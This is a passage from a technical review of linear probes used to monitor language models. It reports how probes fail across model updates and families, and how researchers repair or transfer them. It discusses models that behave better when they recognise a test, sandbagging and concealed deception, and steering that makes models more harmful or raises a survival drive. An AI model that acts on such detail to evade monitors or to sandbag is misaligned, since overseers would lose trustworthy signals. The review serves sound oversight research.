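More training does not always move activations further. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters on three datasets, and in each case the average activation for harmless prompts had shifted further after 25 steps than after 400. On one safety dataset, the shift was 59 units after 25 steps and 23 after 400. This could help explain why brief adapter training sometimes harms a probe more than a developer's full release does, though nobody has tested that directly on Duan's adapters.

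Averages can hide large drops like those Duan counted. When Tsatsos fixed one layer for Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell by an average of 0.019 after distillation, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy.

### Has the information moved or disappeared?

A frozen probe can fail because the successor model represents the property along a different direction (drift) or no longer represents it clearly (erasure). Refitting the probe helps tell these apart, since a new probe can recover performance lost to drift but not to erasure. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which points strongly to drift.

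Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, using a method called realignment. This is the translation described earlier, applied to a model and its own successor. Duan ran prompts through both models and fitted a matrix A that maps the updated model's activations at a given layer back onto the original's. The old probe then takes each new activation, multiplied by A, as its input. Every probe at that layer can use the same matrix. Fitting the matrix requires the original model or activations saved from it.

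Duan tried this in 216 cells, and realignment repaired all 111 that had lost enough AUROC to need it. The standard was lenient, since a cell counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the results were much better than that. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The results were much worse when Duan replaced A with a random rotation or fitted it on mismatched pairs, so the repair depends on matching the two models' activations for the same prompt.

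This also supports drift. A matrix fitted without labels cannot add information about which prompts contain personal data, so the updated activations must still have contained that information.

But some losses persist after refitting. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The rest could mean that the information had partly disappeared, or that a linear probe could no longer read it. Reinforcement learning can therefore weaken probes, although it did not do so in the models that Tsatsos excluded.

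### The old alarm threshold

AUROC does not measure whether the old threshold still works, so Shire and Kim tested this by setting each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and keeping that threshold when the model changed. In 10 of their 18 tests, the false alarm rate at least doubled. In the worst case, turning the base version of Mistral-7B into a chat model raised the rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006.

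A moderate shift in a probe's scores is enough to make it flag many more harmless prompts. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and the probe flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

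Scores can also move the other way. The share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37% between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, while AUROC barely changed. An operator who watched only the number of alarms might mistake this for an improvement.

Realignment does not reliably fix the threshold. Duan does not specify how the matrix was fitted, so Shire and Kim tried two standard methods, both of which preserved AUROC. The false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 settings with ridge regression, which keeps the entries of the matrix small, and in 13 of them with a matrix restricted to rotations and reflections.

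Shire and Kim got better results with a simpler remedy. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from the resulting scores, which needs no new labels. In the nine tests where they tried this, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. The share of harmful prompts caught was mostly close to its old level or higher, but for Mistral-7B it fell from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on the other.

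The stored prompts have to be reliably harmless. When Shire and Kim hid ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 reference prompts, those ten used up the whole 1% allowance for false alarms. This pushed the new threshold above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe caught less than 2% of harmful ones.

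## Can a probe be translated between model families?

A probe trained on one model family can often work on another if researchers first convert the two models' activations into a common form. They can fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, or describe each text by how closely it resembles a fixed set of reference texts. Probes translated in these ways have kept most of their above-chance AUROC in most tests. But some have dropped to chance on models where probes trained directly on the model work well, and a team without labelled examples from the new model could not tell that this had happened.

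### Fitting a map between two models

To translate a probe from a source model, such as Llama, to a target model, such as Qwen, a team can use the kind of map introduced earlier, fitted on unlabelled texts. Such a map is called affine. Fitted from the source to the target, it is

h_target ≈ A h_source + c

Here h_source and h_target are the two models' activations for the same text, and the team chooses the matrix A and offset c that minimize the average squared error. Models from different families split text into different tokens, but the team can avoid having to match tokens by using only the activation at the end of each text.

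Translating a probe requires the opposite map, from Qwen's activations back to Llama's. Multiplying the probe's weights by A instead gives the wrong result if A stretches some directions more than others. In a hypothetical example, the source model has activations (x₁, x₂), the target has (x₁, 3x₂), and a probe with weights (1, 1) scores x₁ + x₂ on the source. To give the same score on the target, the weights have to be (1, 1/3). Multiplying the original weights by A gives (1, 3), which scores x₁ + 9x₂.

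Multiplying by A is correct for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often. A steering vector is usually a difference between activations, so it transforms as they do. Several of the best-known results on maps between models concern steering vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about probes.

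With ordinary least squares, the team could get the same translated probe more directly. They could record the source probe's score for each shared text, then fit a linear formula that predicts those scores from the target's activations. The weights are identical because least squares fits each output separately, and the probe's score is a weighted sum of those outputs. The choice of shared texts matters because if hardly any of them involve harm, the scores vary mostly for other reasons, and the formula may track those instead. Fitting the whole matrix has the advantage that the team can reuse it for any number of probes.

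### What maps have carried over

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between the activations of a smaller and a larger model in each of three families: Pythia (70 and 160 million parameters), GPT-2 (small and medium) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). They fitted both directions at once and added a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back failed to return the original. They paired a given layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger one whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

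They then used a probe from the smaller Pythia model on the larger one. Its average accuracy across eight classification datasets was about the same as that of a probe trained on the larger model itself.

The maps lost a lot of other information. Chen and colleagues ran text through the earlier layers of the smaller Gemma model, mapped the activations across, and ran the result through the later layers of the larger one. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 39% higher than the larger model's normal loss. For GPT-2 the increase was 11%, which left the combined model no better than the smaller one on its own. A probe can still work despite such errors because its score changes only if the error has a component along the probe's direction.

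Chen and colleagues used transferred steering vectors to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in other languages. The transferred vector worked about as well as the model's own for some languages but had almost no effect for others.

Each of these pairs shares a tokenizer and training data, so translating a probe within them is easier than between model families. Sadeghi and Becker translated probes across families, between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the probes kept most of their performance.

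Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, report almost perfect transfer of steering vectors between families. They fitted linear maps, without an offset, between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested vectors for eleven concepts, including a survival instinct. Without steering, Llama 2 gave an average probability of 33.9% to answers that expressed this instinct. The probability rose to 60.0% with its own vector, 59.95% with one from Qwen2 and 59.97% with one from Llama 3.1. For harmfulness, all three vectors raised the share of harmful responses from 0% to 96%.

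The close agreement is partly built into the method. In these tests, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the same texts that they had used to extract the steering vector. For seven of the concepts, including survival instinct, the vector is the average difference between the activations for paired texts, one that expresses the concept (+) and one that does not (−). Mapping it to the target gives

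A · mean(h_source⁺ − h_source⁻) = mean(A h_source⁺ − A h_source⁻) ≈ mean(h_target⁺ − h_target⁻)

The last expression is the target's own steering vector, so if the map fits these texts well, the transferred vector has to match it. A map from a model with a width of 4,096 can generally fit any set of fewer than 4,096 texts exactly, whether or not the two models organise concepts similarly.

A map fitted on texts about other concepts avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues report that such maps also transfer steering vectors, which is better evidence of shared structure. They also found that vectors from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters could steer one with 7 billion.

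A team has to fit a new map for every pair of models. According to Bakker and Louizos, the method in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), also learns a separate map from each source model to each target model, which it uses to transfer interventions such as steering. Bakker and Louizos designed their own method to avoid fitting a map for each pair.

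### Describing a text by its angles to other texts

Bakker and Louizos run the same set of anchors, or reference texts, through every model. For each new text x, they compute the angle between its activation and the activation for each anchor aᵢ:

angleᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x) · h(aᵢ) / (|h(x)| |h(aᵢ)|) )

Here |h| is the length of an activation. The probe takes these angles as input instead of the activation itself. The experiments used 300 anchors for quiz questions and mathematics and 600 for safety, so every model produces the same number of inputs in the same order, whatever its width. On a single model, the conversion lowers performance only slightly. Anchored probes came within 0.014 AUROC of ordinary ones on all six sets of quiz questions, and on the BeaverTails safety prompts they scored 0.949, compared with 0.965 for ordinary probes.

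Angles also solve the rotation problem. In the earlier two-dimensional example, model A represents harmful requests at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0), and model B has the same representations rotated by 90°, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose A represents an anchor at (1, 1), which is 45° from the harmful requests and 135° from the harmless ones. In B, the anchor is at (−1, 1), and the angles are the same. A probe that flags everything within 90° of the anchor therefore works on both models.

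Uneven stretching does change the angles. Suppose the same anchor is at (1, 1) and two requests are at (2, 1) and (1, 3). The first request is closer in angle to the anchor, 18° away compared with 27° for the second. If another model stretches the second coordinate by three, the anchor moves to (1, 3) and the requests move to (2, 3) and (1, 9). The second request is now closer, 12° away compared with 15° for the first, so a probe that relies on this anchor ranks the two requests in the opposite order.

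Shifting all the activations by the same amount also changes the angles. If a model adds 5 to the second coordinate, model A's harmful and harmless requests move to (1, 5) and (−1, 5), and the angle between them shrinks from 180° to 23°. An affine map can correct for both kinds of distortion because the team fits it to the two models, but anchors work only to the extent that the models' angles already agree.

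An anchored probe is close to an ordinary linear probe. If it used cosines instead of angles, its score would be a weighted sum of the text's similarities to the anchors. That equals the dot product of the text's activation, scaled to length one, with a weighted sum of the anchors' activations, each also scaled to length one. The team is therefore carrying over the weights, such as 2 for anchor 1 and -1 for anchor 2, and using them to build a direction from the target model's own activations.

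Bakker and Louizos take the anchors from the probe's training data, so the team has to run several hundred training examples through the target model, much as it would to refit the probe. If the label is a property of the text, such as which answer to a quiz question is correct, the existing labels remain valid and the team could use them to train a new probe. The method saves more work when the labels depend on the target model's behaviour, as with unsafe answers, because training a new probe would then require labelling a new set of examples.

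### Joining all the layers

The best layer for a probe differs between models, and a team without labels from the target model cannot search for it. Bakker and Louizos avoid choosing a layer by joining the activations from every layer into one list before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.

They do not rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations count for more. The dot product of two joined lists is the sum of the dot products at each layer, and each of these grows with the lengths of both activations. Suppose a model has two layers, and for both texts the activation has length 1 at the first layer and length 10 at the second. The cosine between the joined lists is then

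(1 × cos₁ + 100 × cos₂) / 101

where cos₁ and cos₂ are the cosines at each layer. A layer with activations ten times as long has a hundred times the weight. Activations in the residual stream usually get longer with depth, so the joined version probably reflects mainly the later layers.

This seems to do little harm in practice. Bakker and Louizos also tried anchored probes that read a single layer, at a depth chosen using data from the source models, and found no consistent advantage for either version.

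### How much performance anchored probes keep

Bakker and Louizos tested the quiz and safety probes on two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B, treating each in turn as the target. They also used a procedure they call calibration, in which they tested each source model's probe on the other source models, where labels are available, and applied the best one to the target.

| What the probe predicts | Anchored probe trained on the target | Calibrated transfer | Share kept |
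|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answer the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Correct quiz answer | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Unsafe answer (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81.1% |
| Unsafe answer (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 | 89.6% |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

For safety, Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep 85.0% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probes. They average the two datasets before taking the ratio. The average AUROC is 0.850 for transferred probes and 0.912 for the target's own, or 0.350 and 0.412 above the chance level of 0.5.

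The results look weaker on other measures. Measured by d′, the share kept on BeaverTails is about 67% instead of 81%. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat. The BeaverTails estimates are also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.046 on the AUROC, partly because few of the answers were unsafe.

The quiz and safety averages mix transfers within and between families. The group of six has two Llama models and three Qwen models, so 8 of the 30 possible transfers stay within a family. Calibration can also pick a model from the target's own family. The mathematics test covers only transfers between families, because its four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B) each come from a different family. The comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also crosses families. Across the quiz tasks, anchored probes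 averaged 0.940 between these two models, compared with 0.480 for untranslated probes.

### What the quiz probes may be detecting

A probe could predict the correct answer on an unfamiliar model just by detecting which answer the model is about to give, since models usually answer these questions correctly. Its success would not by itself show that it had found a shared representation of truth. On the two-option questions, the six models were right 95.8% of the time on SciQ (science questions), 87.4% on MMLU (general knowledge) and 68.8% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Since the correct answers are split about evenly between A and B, a probe that detected only the model's choice would have an AUROC close to these accuracies. It would probably do better if it also detected the model's confidence.

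Calibrated transfer reached 0.993 on SciQ and 0.962 on MMLU, but only 0.731 on TruthfulQA, where the target's own anchored probe averaged 0.891. The 0.731 score is not far above the roughly 0.69 achievable using the model's choice alone.

Transfer was worst for Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 55.8% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, slightly worse than guessing, although its own probe worked well. Across all 36 combinations of target model and quiz, probes transferred better when the target answered more accurately (rank correlation 0.976).

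An experiment with three sizes of Llama model on MMLU fits the same pattern. A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe scored 0.505 on the 1-billion-parameter model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes from larger models may rely on finer distinctions that the smallest model lacks or represents differently. We would also expect these results if the transferred probes mostly detect which answer the model chose, since the choices of a model that is often wrong are a poor guide to the correct answer.

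### Models outside the original group

Bakker and Louizos also tested the finished probes on models they had not used to choose them. For quizzes and safety, these were OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table compares each transferred probe with an anchored probe trained on the target model.

| Target | Correct quiz answer, transferred | Correct quiz answer, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe |
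|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.902 | 0.926 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.944 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

The quiz probes transferred well to all three. The safety probe kept 95% of its above-chance AUROC on OLMo but only 61% on Gemma, where the standard error was 0.114.

The probe failed to transfer to GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics. It reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. The transferred version scored 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785. The information was therefore present in GPT-OSS, but the rule learned on the other models did not detect it.

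GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Bakker and Louizos suggest that this design may have contributed to the failure. It was the only such model in the mathematics test, so they could not separate the effect of the design from that of other differences between the models. GPT-OSS also ran with its reasoning effort set to medium, so its first 128 tokens may have been a different kind of text from the solutions that the other models wrote. A team would not have foreseen this failure from the quiz results.

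Changing the data along with the model made the results worse, especially for safety. When the model was also new, calibrated probes trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on Toxic-chat, and those trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.796 on BeaverTails. Much of the loss on Toxic-chat was due to the new prompts, since even a probe that stayed on the same model scored only 0.702. The mathematics probe scored 0.705 on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, which was better than the 0.630 scored by an ordinary probe that changed dataset but stayed on the same model.

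Transfer depended less on the exact set of anchors. Using anywhere from 100 to 400 made little difference on most of the quizzes. In another test, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchors corresponded between two models and tried to match them using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes that used this mostly wrong matching still kept over 90% of their AUROC, perhaps because mismatched anchors were often similar in meaning.

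### Do directions in different families agree?

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used anchors to compare directions as well as to transfer detectors. They studied five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. Their anchors were 300 prompts from 15 standard benchmarks. They subtracted the average anchor activation before measuring similarities between texts, which removes the effect of any shift shared by all the activations.

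The direction for each of ten "behavioural axes", such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment, is the difference between the class means of 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. Its cosines with the 300 anchors form a list of 300 numbers, which can be compared across models of any width.

The lists for the same axis had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. For refusal, the similarity was between 0.87 and 0.94. The raw refusal directions of unrelated models have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01, so the anchors reveal a similarity that the raw coordinates don't show. But with Gemma, the average fell to 0.19. It was about 0.62 for mathematics but slightly negative for scientific reasoning and factual questions.

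For each model, Kim and Han tried several depths and kept the layer where its directions agreed best with those of the other families, which probably raises the 0.79 somewhat. This choice also uses directions computed from labelled examples on every model. If the target was included, this conflicts with the aim of transferring to a model without such examples. The choice seems to have little effect on detection, since using a layer five-eighths of the way through every model instead gave an average AUROC of 0.907, within 0.003 of the result with the chosen layers.

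Probes were trained on the anchor similarities from four models and applied to a fifth. The average AUROC was 0.95 when the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 0.74 when it was Gemma.

Several of the axes, though, contrast datasets on different subjects. For toxicity, the positive examples are toxic online comments and the negative ones are news articles. For mathematics, Kim and Han compare school word problems with exam questions on other subjects, and for factual questions they compare exam questions with survey questions about opinions. A detector could separate these pairs by topic or style without representing the behaviour.

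The four axes of this kind, which include scientific reasoning, averaged 0.985 on the four models other than Gemma. The six whose positive and negative examples come from the same dataset averaged 0.92, with 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for emotion. Refusal is one of the more convincing cases because its positive and negative examples came from one dataset and the probe, without further training, also scored 0.96 on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words. The probe scored 0.81 on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful and harmless requests.

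In a second test, a classifier predicted which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to. It was right 83% of the time for the four similar models and 16% of the time for Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. Kim and Han used only positive examples to stop the classifier from exploiting differences between the negative datasets. But most of the positive sets also come from different datasets, so the classifier could succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

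Gemma's low similarity did not prevent transfer in both directions. When Kim and Han trained probes on Gemma alone and applied them to Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.922, slightly below the 0.938 to 0.951 for probes trained on Llama, Qwen or Phi alone. The similarity between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer, as the angle of rotation was for distilled models.

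Uneven stretching may explain Gemma's behaviour, since it distorts angles but can be corrected by an affine map. Sadeghi and Becker's affine maps successfully transferred probes to and from a Gemma model. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies used different tasks and neither compared both methods on the same models.

Kim and Han also used the weighted-anchor recipe to turn the average of the source models' directions into a steering vector for Mistral. They compared its effect at the strongest negative and positive settings. On harmful prompts, the share of responses that a safety classifier rated safe rose by 22 percentage points, compared with 31 for Mistral's own direction and 3 for a random one. For sentiment, the transferred direction had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own.

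### Learning which relations transfer

CHORD, Deng and colleagues' detector of invented answers, uses relations within a single question and answer, whereas anchors describe a text by its relation to other texts. It compares activations across layers and tokens, and across blocks of coordinates within each activation.

Deng and colleagues first tried a simple version with fixed formulas. It weights pairs of activation blocks by the distance between their contents and by how close together they are in the text and in the model. It then averages the blocks using these weights and feeds the result into a small neural network. Across five pairs of models, the AUROC after transfer was about 0.69 to 0.73, whereas the same kind of network stayed close to chance on raw activations.

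CHORD learns the relations instead of fixing them. It treats each combination of layer, token and block as a point in a network, and computes the distance between every two points' positions and the similarity of their content. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each relation and combines this information into a probability that the answer is true. During training, Deng and colleagues repeatedly set aside one source model and favoured changes to the detector that also helped on that model. CHORD needs labelled answers from several source models but none from the target.

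The main test used two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) for training and the third for testing. Across eight target models and seven benchmarks, CHORD averaged an AUROC of 0.804. InterrogateLLM, the best method that needs no training, averaged 0.715, and the ordinary trained detectors averaged about 0.5. CHORD scored highest in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over InterrogateLLM was largest on tasks involving software tools (0.856 against 0.742) and smallest on coding (0.734 against 0.694).

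This lead required both the attention mechanism and the special training. The average fell to 0.708 without the attention mechanism and to 0.727 with ordinary training, both about the same as InterrogateLLM's average.

It is less clear why CHORD transfers so well than why anchors do. Distances between whole activations stay the same under rotation, but CHORD also uses raw numbers from each block, which have no fixed meaning across families. Holding out some models during training may lead the detector to rely on relations that are stable across models. The comparisons with parts removed are consistent with this, but they do not show directly what the detector uses.

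The main test used target models that were new to CHORD, on benchmarks that were already familiar to it. A separate test used held-out benchmarks but kept the model the same, and CHORD averaged 0.780. Deng and colleagues did not test a new model and a new benchmark together. Bakker and Louizos's safety probes did much worse on that combination.

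## Does the same procedure yield a working detector when it is refitted on each model?

Refitting a probe on each model avoids mismatched coordinates and usually gives a detector that beats chance. Researchers have done this on dozens of models for deception and for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The probes vary considerably in quality, and knowing which layer or wording works best on one model often helps little in choosing one for another.

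### What stays fixed and what a team has to choose again

When a team refits a probe, it keeps the recipe (the contrasting texts, labels, token position and fitting method) but has to choose the layer and threshold again. Some recipes include an instruction on how the model should behave, which the team may also need to reword.

A fair test uses one set of labelled examples to make these choices and another to measure the result. If the team tries every layer on the test examples and reports the best, the result is partly luck. With 200 examples in each class, the AUROC of a useless probe typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03, so the best of 30 independent useless probes would score about 0.56. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but it is present in many published results.

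*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The researchers split 400 labelled prompts into 280 for training and 120 for testing, and kept this split throughout. They also balanced the order of the answer options in both sets, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the letter A or B.

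### One recipe for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) introduced the most widely reused probe recipe in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They developed it on Llama-3.3-70B, using 203 multiple-choice questions such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Each question appears twice, once with the answer that fits a test and once with the one that fits ordinary use. At each layer, they take the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer as a direction. To score a new prompt, they project each token's activation onto this direction and average the results.

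The test set was 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half resembling tests and half resembling ordinary requests. The best of the 80 layers was layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.816. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, and one that counted special characters scored 0.598. A random direction scored 0.517, but Nguyen and colleagues tried it only at layer 23 instead of taking its best score across all 80 layers.

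They used the SAD labels to choose the layer and threshold, but not to fit the direction. With the same layer and threshold, the probe also accurately classified prompts from several other datasets, which is a fairer test.

Chaudhary and colleagues then refitted the procedure on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They concluded that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law, so each doubling in size multiplies it by the same factor.

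Chaudhary and colleagues scored each probe by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe that ranks prompts backwards with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.7. Two of the families had only two sizes, and GPT-OSS had one. The researchers also left out the Qwen 2.5 models, whose probes did not improve steadily with size, because they suspected these models had seen benchmark questions in training.

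Manek applied the procedure to 11 models, including Qwen models, in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer and how far through the model that layer lies.

| Model | AUROC on SAD | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% |
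| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% |

The recipe beat chance on every model, but on Gemma 2 27B it did no better than counting special characters. Performance did not generally improve with model size. As size increased, AUROC fell steadily in Gemma 2 and went up and down in Qwen 2.5, and the best probe was on a model with 1 billion parameters. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised SAD. Qwen was no better than the other models at completing SAD questions, and the SAD text was less predictable than similar text for all the models.

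*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUROC at the best layer for 36 model variants. It ranges from 0.595 to 0.860, with a median of 0.73. In the chat versions of Gemma 3, the AUROC rises with size, from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.810 at 12 billion, which agrees with Chaudhary and colleagues' result for that family. In the chat versions of Llama 3.2, it falls with size, from 0.860 to 0.696.

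These figures are also a poor measure of how much information each model contains. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the recipe's best AUROC was 0.707. Nayan and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe on the same model using SAD prompts, and it scored 0.996 on held-out ones. A low score can therefore mean that the recipe suits a model badly, so a trend in AUROC across model sizes may not reflect a trend in evaluation awareness.

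### How stable is the best layer?

Manek found a shift towards earlier layers in larger Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models. If this shift were reliable, a team could use it to search fewer layers on a new model.

Nayan and colleagues tested several of the same models as Manek, which gives a rough check. For the two Llama 3.2 models, the AUROCs agree to within about 0.01 and the best layers are at nearly the same depth. For Gemma 2 9B, Manek found the best layer near the end of the model, but Nayan and colleagues found it at layer 4. They used only some of the SAD prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

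The best layer can also change when the test prompts change. Nayan and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on a second set of prompts for ten Gemma variants. The best layer moved from 16 to 47 for the chat version of Gemma 3 12B, and from 46 to 2 for the base version. The shift that Manek reports may therefore be partly due to SAD rather than the models.

The recipe works at some layers of each model and fails or ranks the prompts backwards at others, so a team needs labelled examples to find a layer that works. When AUROC is averaged over all layers, the median across the 36 variants is 0.52, barely better than guessing.

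### Adjustments for particular models

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau used a different procedure in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built their detector from final-token activations on 16 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether the model is talking to a real user or an evaluator. They tested it on ordinary conversations from WildChat and prompts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models from four families, while random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer.

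Nemotron-49B, which Nvidia made from a Llama model, behaved differently from the other five. Its final-token probe worked only in the first few layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens instead, the later layers separated the two kinds of prompt but in the wrong order, with an AUROC of about 0.3. With a threshold set on two other benchmarks, covering mathematics and common misconceptions, the probe did worse than chance on MASK. A team that checked only those two benchmarks would have deployed the probe with its scores reversed.

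*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes used to predict when a model would produce a particular marker in its output. Four directions built from contrasting texts had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks. One of them scored 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark but below 0.5 on WildChat. The best of the ten probes, at a position just before the model starts reasoning, had a median of 0.661.

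Prompt format also affects how well a detector works. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat formats on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default format gave a substantially higher AUROC than the other two.

Methods that question a model directly, instead of reading its activations, also need adjusting for each model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models to judge whether a transcript comes from a test. Choosing the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the labelled transcripts, gave better results on the remaining transcripts than using the same questions for every model.

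### Deception probes and the wording of instructions

Most recent deception probes follow a procedure from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The model is told to be either honest or deceptive, and the same factual statement is then supplied as its reply in both cases. Logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The probe ignores the last five tokens of the statement so that it cannot learn whether the statement turns out to be true. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

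Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, refitted this recipe on Gemma-2-9B and got much weaker results. With the original instructions, the AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. It was 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK. Gemma wrote its own answers for these tests, so the tests were not identical to Llama's. But probes trained on examples from the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so Gemma's activations did contain the necessary information.

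To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, layers, factual statements and tokens. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
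| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Layer choice explained only a small share of the variation, but the comparison on Gemma covered just layers 20, 25 and 31 out of 42, so it doesn't show that a team can choose any layer. The best wording may also differ between the two models, even though wording explained a similar share of the variation on each. For example, if one instruction gave 0.9 on Gemma and 0.6 on Llama, and another gave the reverse, wording would explain all the variation on each model, but the best choice for one would be the worst for the other.

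Rewording the instruction helped only modestly when Natarajan and colleagues looked for one probe to cover all the datasets. Using 150 labelled examples to choose the best overall instruction raised the average AUROC on Gemma from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this used the test labels, so it is an upper limit on what a team could expect. The most useful instructions tended to match the kind of deception in the dataset, such as concealment for sandbagging.

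### Model size and robustness

Deception probes seem to improve with model size more consistently than evaluation-awareness probes. In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby and colleagues (2026) report that AUROC rises by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters. The correlation between size and performance was 0.81 across 12 models with 0.5 billion to 176 billion parameters. The best layer varied with the model and the task. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on insider trading and 78% on another test, which offers a way to rely less on a single layer.

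In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) used the same procedure to fit deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using factual questions that the model had to answer honestly or falsely. The probes were nearly perfect on all four, so this easy test left almost no room for scores to rise with model size. The probes did much worse when the models answered in eight unusual styles, such as that of a pirate or a Shakespearean character.

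| Gemma 3 model | Best layer | AUROC, normal style | Average AUROC, eight other styles |
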